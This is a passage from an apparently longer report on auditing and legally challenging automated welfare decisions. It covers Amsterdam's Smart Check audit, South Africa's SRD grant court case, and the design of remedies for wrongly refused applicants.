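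### Testing Amsterdam's data from a distance

Lighthouse Reports had Smart Check's code but could not check the city's claims without data on real applicants, which data protection law prevented the city from sharing. Instead, the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them on its own computers and shared only totals.

The city gave the journalists four numbers for each group of applicants: how many people the model had rightly flagged, wrongly flagged, rightly passed over and wrongly passed over. It divided applicants in eight ways, including by gender, age, citizenship and parenthood. The numbers covered the training data, the first trial and the live pilot, and the model before and after its correction. The journalists could use them to calculate every common measure of fairness, so they did not have to accept the one the city had chosen. They found this way that the correction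 had made matters worse for parents.

Separate totals for each group don't show how many people belong to more than one, though. Suppose a model wrongly flags 100 people, of whom 50 are women and 50 are migrants. The number of migrant women could be anything from 0 to 50. To get that number, the journalists would have had to ask for the combination in advance or persuade the city to run another test.

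A bigger problem is that the city was checking itself. Lighthouse Reports acknowledges that Amsterdam could have supplied wrong or invented numbers. It saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not reproduce how it had split the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the corrected model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain, though the conclusions stayed the same. The discrepancies look more like poor record-keeping than fraud, but an outsider cannot easily tell which it was.

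As a simple check, auditors can compare totals. The city's records list every applicant as either a man or a woman, and as either Dutch or not, so the total for men and women should match the total for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants unless data are missing. Auditors can also send the deployer an invented dataset whose results they have already calculated. If the deployer returns the right answers, it has probably run the code correctly, though it could still have left people out of the real data. An independent person could watch the test to reduce that risk.

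Lighthouse Reports suggests that such remote access could become a template for auditing public algorithms. It seems a good one for authorities willing to cooperate. The home-care agency's new managers would probably refuse, and then only somebody with legal powers could make them run the tests.

### Complaints to an ombudsman or regulator

An ombudsman or regulator can usually demand internal records, and complaining costs little. The main risk is that the investigator treats the complaint as one person's problem. The agency might restore one woman's care and close the file, much as Australia's tribunals corrected individual Robodebt debts while the scheme went on. The complainant should request an investigation of the system, include evidence of a pattern, such as the 18 files with the same error, and name the records that would settle the matter.

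An ombudsman can generally only recommend changes, and the deployer can decline them. The Australian government did so when the Commonwealth Ombudsman proposed letting assessors override the aged care algorithm. A data protection regulator can impose a fine or order a practice to stop, but the complaint from Uber's French drivers took six years to produce the largest fine, and the drivers received none of it. People who need money or care soon should pursue their own appeals alongside any complaint.

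### South Africa's grant case

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant, now R370 a month, relied on the automated bank check that cost Buhle Sibya her payment. Twala (2025), who heard the High Court challenge, writes that the social security agency, Sassa, refused anyone whose deposits in a month exceeded R624. Sassa also checked government databases on matters such as tax, unemployment insurance and student aid, but it used the bank check's result when the two disagreed.

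Applicants could appeal online within 90 days, but they could not submit new evidence, and the application form had not let them include any either. Someone who had looked after a neighbour's money for a week therefore had no way to explain the deposit.

Wits University describes a fall from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million, but the two figures come from different parts of the judgment. A more direct comparison is between March and April 2022, when new regulations took effect. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, and applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. Sassa approved about 69% of applications in both months, so the number of recipients halved because far fewer people applied. An agency that monitored only its refusal rate would have missed this drop.

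Automation was not the only possible cause of the fall. The same regulations also required people to apply online and cut the income limit from R595 to R350 a month. Both sides accepted that stricter criteria had caused the fall, but nobody measured how much each change contributed.

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a movement of grant recipients and their supporters, began the case in July 2023. The institute says 79 grant applicants gave sworn statements. The state did not contradict their evidence about the databases and accepted that they were out of date. Sassa had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The applicants therefore won without seeing any source code or proving an error rate. Home-care applicants could do the same with refusal letters, sworn accounts and whatever the agency had written about its system.

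Twala ruled on 23 January 2025. The table separates his findings from the parties' claims.

| Issue | What the parties claimed | What the High Court found |
|---|---|---|
| Bank checks | The Treasury called them the most reliable proof of income. The applicants said they ignored why money had arrived. | Unfair and unreasonable, because they treat every deposit as income |
| Databases | The applicants cited an estimate that 35% of eligible people were wrongly rejected. | Unreliable, but the court set no error rate |
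| Online-only applications | The state said they were quick and reduced fraud. The applicants said many poor people could not use them. | Invalid, because they exclude eligible people |
| Ban on new evidence in appeals | The state conceded that appeals were too narrow. | Invalid |
| Approved people left unpaid | Both sides accepted that this happened to 10–15% each month. The state blamed early faults and wrong bank details. | Unlawful, and Sassa must produce a plan |
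| Purpose of the checks | The Treasury said they only kept out people who did not qualify. | The state meant them to reduce the number of recipients |

The 35% comes from a 2021 report by university researchers and a Treasury team. They inferred it from the age of the unemployment data and how often people changed jobs, without re-examining refused applications. The report also predates the 2022 regulations. The 33% that the applicants used on appeal is also a claim, not a finding. So is their estimate, reported in SABC News' *SRD grant legal battle heads to Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026), that online-only applications shut out about 14% of eligible people.

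News reports can blur the distinction between what a party argued and what the court found. Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (2026) quotes the judgment as saying that officials stayed within budget by reducing the number of successful claims. Twala was summarising the applicants' argument in that passage, although he later reached much the same conclusion himself.

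The applicants lost on some points. Twala upheld two questions on the application form about how people support themselves, because the answers help establish who qualifies. He also agreed that a scheme of this size needs safeguards against fraud.

The Treasury's best argument was that ignoring gifts, loans and other irregular payments could raise the grant's cost by as much as R60 billion a year, when its budget for 2024/25 was R33.6 billion. Twala found the estimates highly speculative. His judgment describes the R60 billion as an increase in one place and as the new total in another, a difference of more than R30 billion. He was right that a shortage of money cannot justify refusing eligible people arbitrarily, but a government that loses such a case still has to find the money.

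None of this has yet helped the people who were refused. The state had asked for about two years to put things right, but Twala gave it four months to produce its plans. He then gave the state leave to appeal in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025). *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2025) reported that he thought a case of such "complexity and seriousness" deserved the higher court's attention. The appeal has kept his orders from taking effect, according to *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (Sowetan, 2026).

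The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment after its hearing on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled three months later, the South African news site GroundUp reported on 25 November. By then, someone whom Sassa had wrongly refused the grant every month since the High Court's ruling would have lost R8,140. The government has also put its planned replacement for the grant, permanent basic income support, on hold until the court decides.

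### What a remedy must include

A group that wins a case or a settlement should already know what it wants, because a court may order only part of what is needed. Twala ordered a plan for approved people who had not received their money, but he did not require Sassa to reassess people it had wrongly refused or to pay them what they had missed.

The first step is to suspend only the part of the system that does the harm. At the home-care agency, this means suspending refusals, as under the stop rule, and continuing existing care. In South Africa, it would mean paying people whom only the bank check had excluded, until an official had looked at their deposits. Some ineligible people would receive money in the meantime, so the Treasury could reasonably ask for a time limit.

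The agency must then find everyone affected. Suppose the home-care system has wrongly refused 240 people a year for two years. If one in ten complained, correcting only their cases would leave 432 of the 480 without a remedy. To find the others, the agency would have to re-examine all 7,144 refusals from those years. At 45 minutes each, the reviews would occupy its five caseworkers for about eight months, so the agency would need temporary staff.

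The agency can find the people affected much faster by searching its records if the fault left a trace there, such as a wrong entry about a relative. If the form had no question about falls at night, the records won't show who was affected, and the agency must contact people. Contacting them would still miss anyone who gave up before applying. South Africa received 7.7 million fewer applications in a single month, and the people who didn't apply are not on any list of refusals. Finding them would take public notices, help from local organisations and a way to apply in person.

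Correction means changing both the decision and the data behind it. If the agency restores a woman's care but leaves the nonexistent relative in her file, the system may refuse her again next year. The agency should also tell any other office that received the wrong data.

Repaying a cash grant is simple because the agency can add up the missed months, but it cannot deliver two years of missed morning visits afterwards. The agency could refund what families paid for private carers and compensate relatives who gave up working hours, though families that could afford neither would get nothing. A standard sum for each month without care would be less exact but fairer to them. The agency should pay without waiting for a claim wherever its records allow, since people who did not appeal may not claim either.

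Finally, the agency must prove that it has repaired the system before it restarts refusals. The South African applicants proposed a good procedure for this in case the court did not strike down the bank checks outright. The state would have had six months to report on how it was fixing specified faults, and the applicants 15 days to respond. Sassa would have had to ignore the bank checks until the court was satisfied. Delay could then have kept the state from using its software, whereas it normally harms only the people the state has refused.

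For home care, the agency could first run the 480 old cases through the repaired system to check that the known fault is gone. That test would not reveal new faults, so before any letters go out, independent assessors should also visit 300 people whom the repaired process would refuse. The original stop rule allowed up to ten wrong refusals among 300. A limit of five would be better for a restart, because a process that is wrong in 4% of refusals would then pass only about one time in fifty. The stricter limit will sometimes delay a good system, but after two years of wrong refusals the agency should accept that risk.

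### Whether court cases come too late

Critics of litigation can point to long delays, such as the 40-month wait in South Africa and the almost three years between the first warnings about Robodebt and its end. Court cases also favour people with organisations behind them. The grant case needed a think tank, a law clinic and dozens of witnesses. A deaf man who lives alone has little chance of arranging that in a dispute over one hour of home care.

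But other cases involving the same grant moved much faster. In June 2020, about a month after the grant began, a court order ended the exclusion of asylum seekers and special permit holders. In June 2022 Black Sash, a civil society organisation, challenged the R350 income limit among other rules. The parties settled, and by August the limit was R624. By March 2023 Sassa was approving 8.3 million applications, up from 5.6 million in April 2022, although the higher limit may not explain the whole increase.

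The later case was much broader, challenging the checks, the appeals, the size of the grant and the way the government budgets for it. Each part had merit, but the combination gave the Treasury strong reasons to fight the case to the end. A separate case about new evidence in appeals might have settled quickly, since the state conceded that point in court. But better appeals would not have helped people who could not apply online. A group whose members are going hungry may sensibly bring the narrow claim first, then pursue the broad one alongside it.

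Litigation can also change a policy before any judgment. Twala quotes an earlier Constitutional Court case in which Johannesburg kept revising its free water policy while residents were suing over it. The court thought that having to explain the policy had "shone a bright, cold light" on it. The residents' lawyers complained about these revisions, but they improved the policy.

The objection about organised groups is harder to answer. A public-interest case can help people who never heard of it, as the South African ruling would if it survives the appeal. But the organisation still chooses which faults to challenge, and it will naturally choose those its members know about. Legal aid and open consultation before filing would widen the choice somewhat. A remedy that makes the deployer search for everyone affected would also help, because a deaf man who lives alone would get his hour of care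 back without suing.
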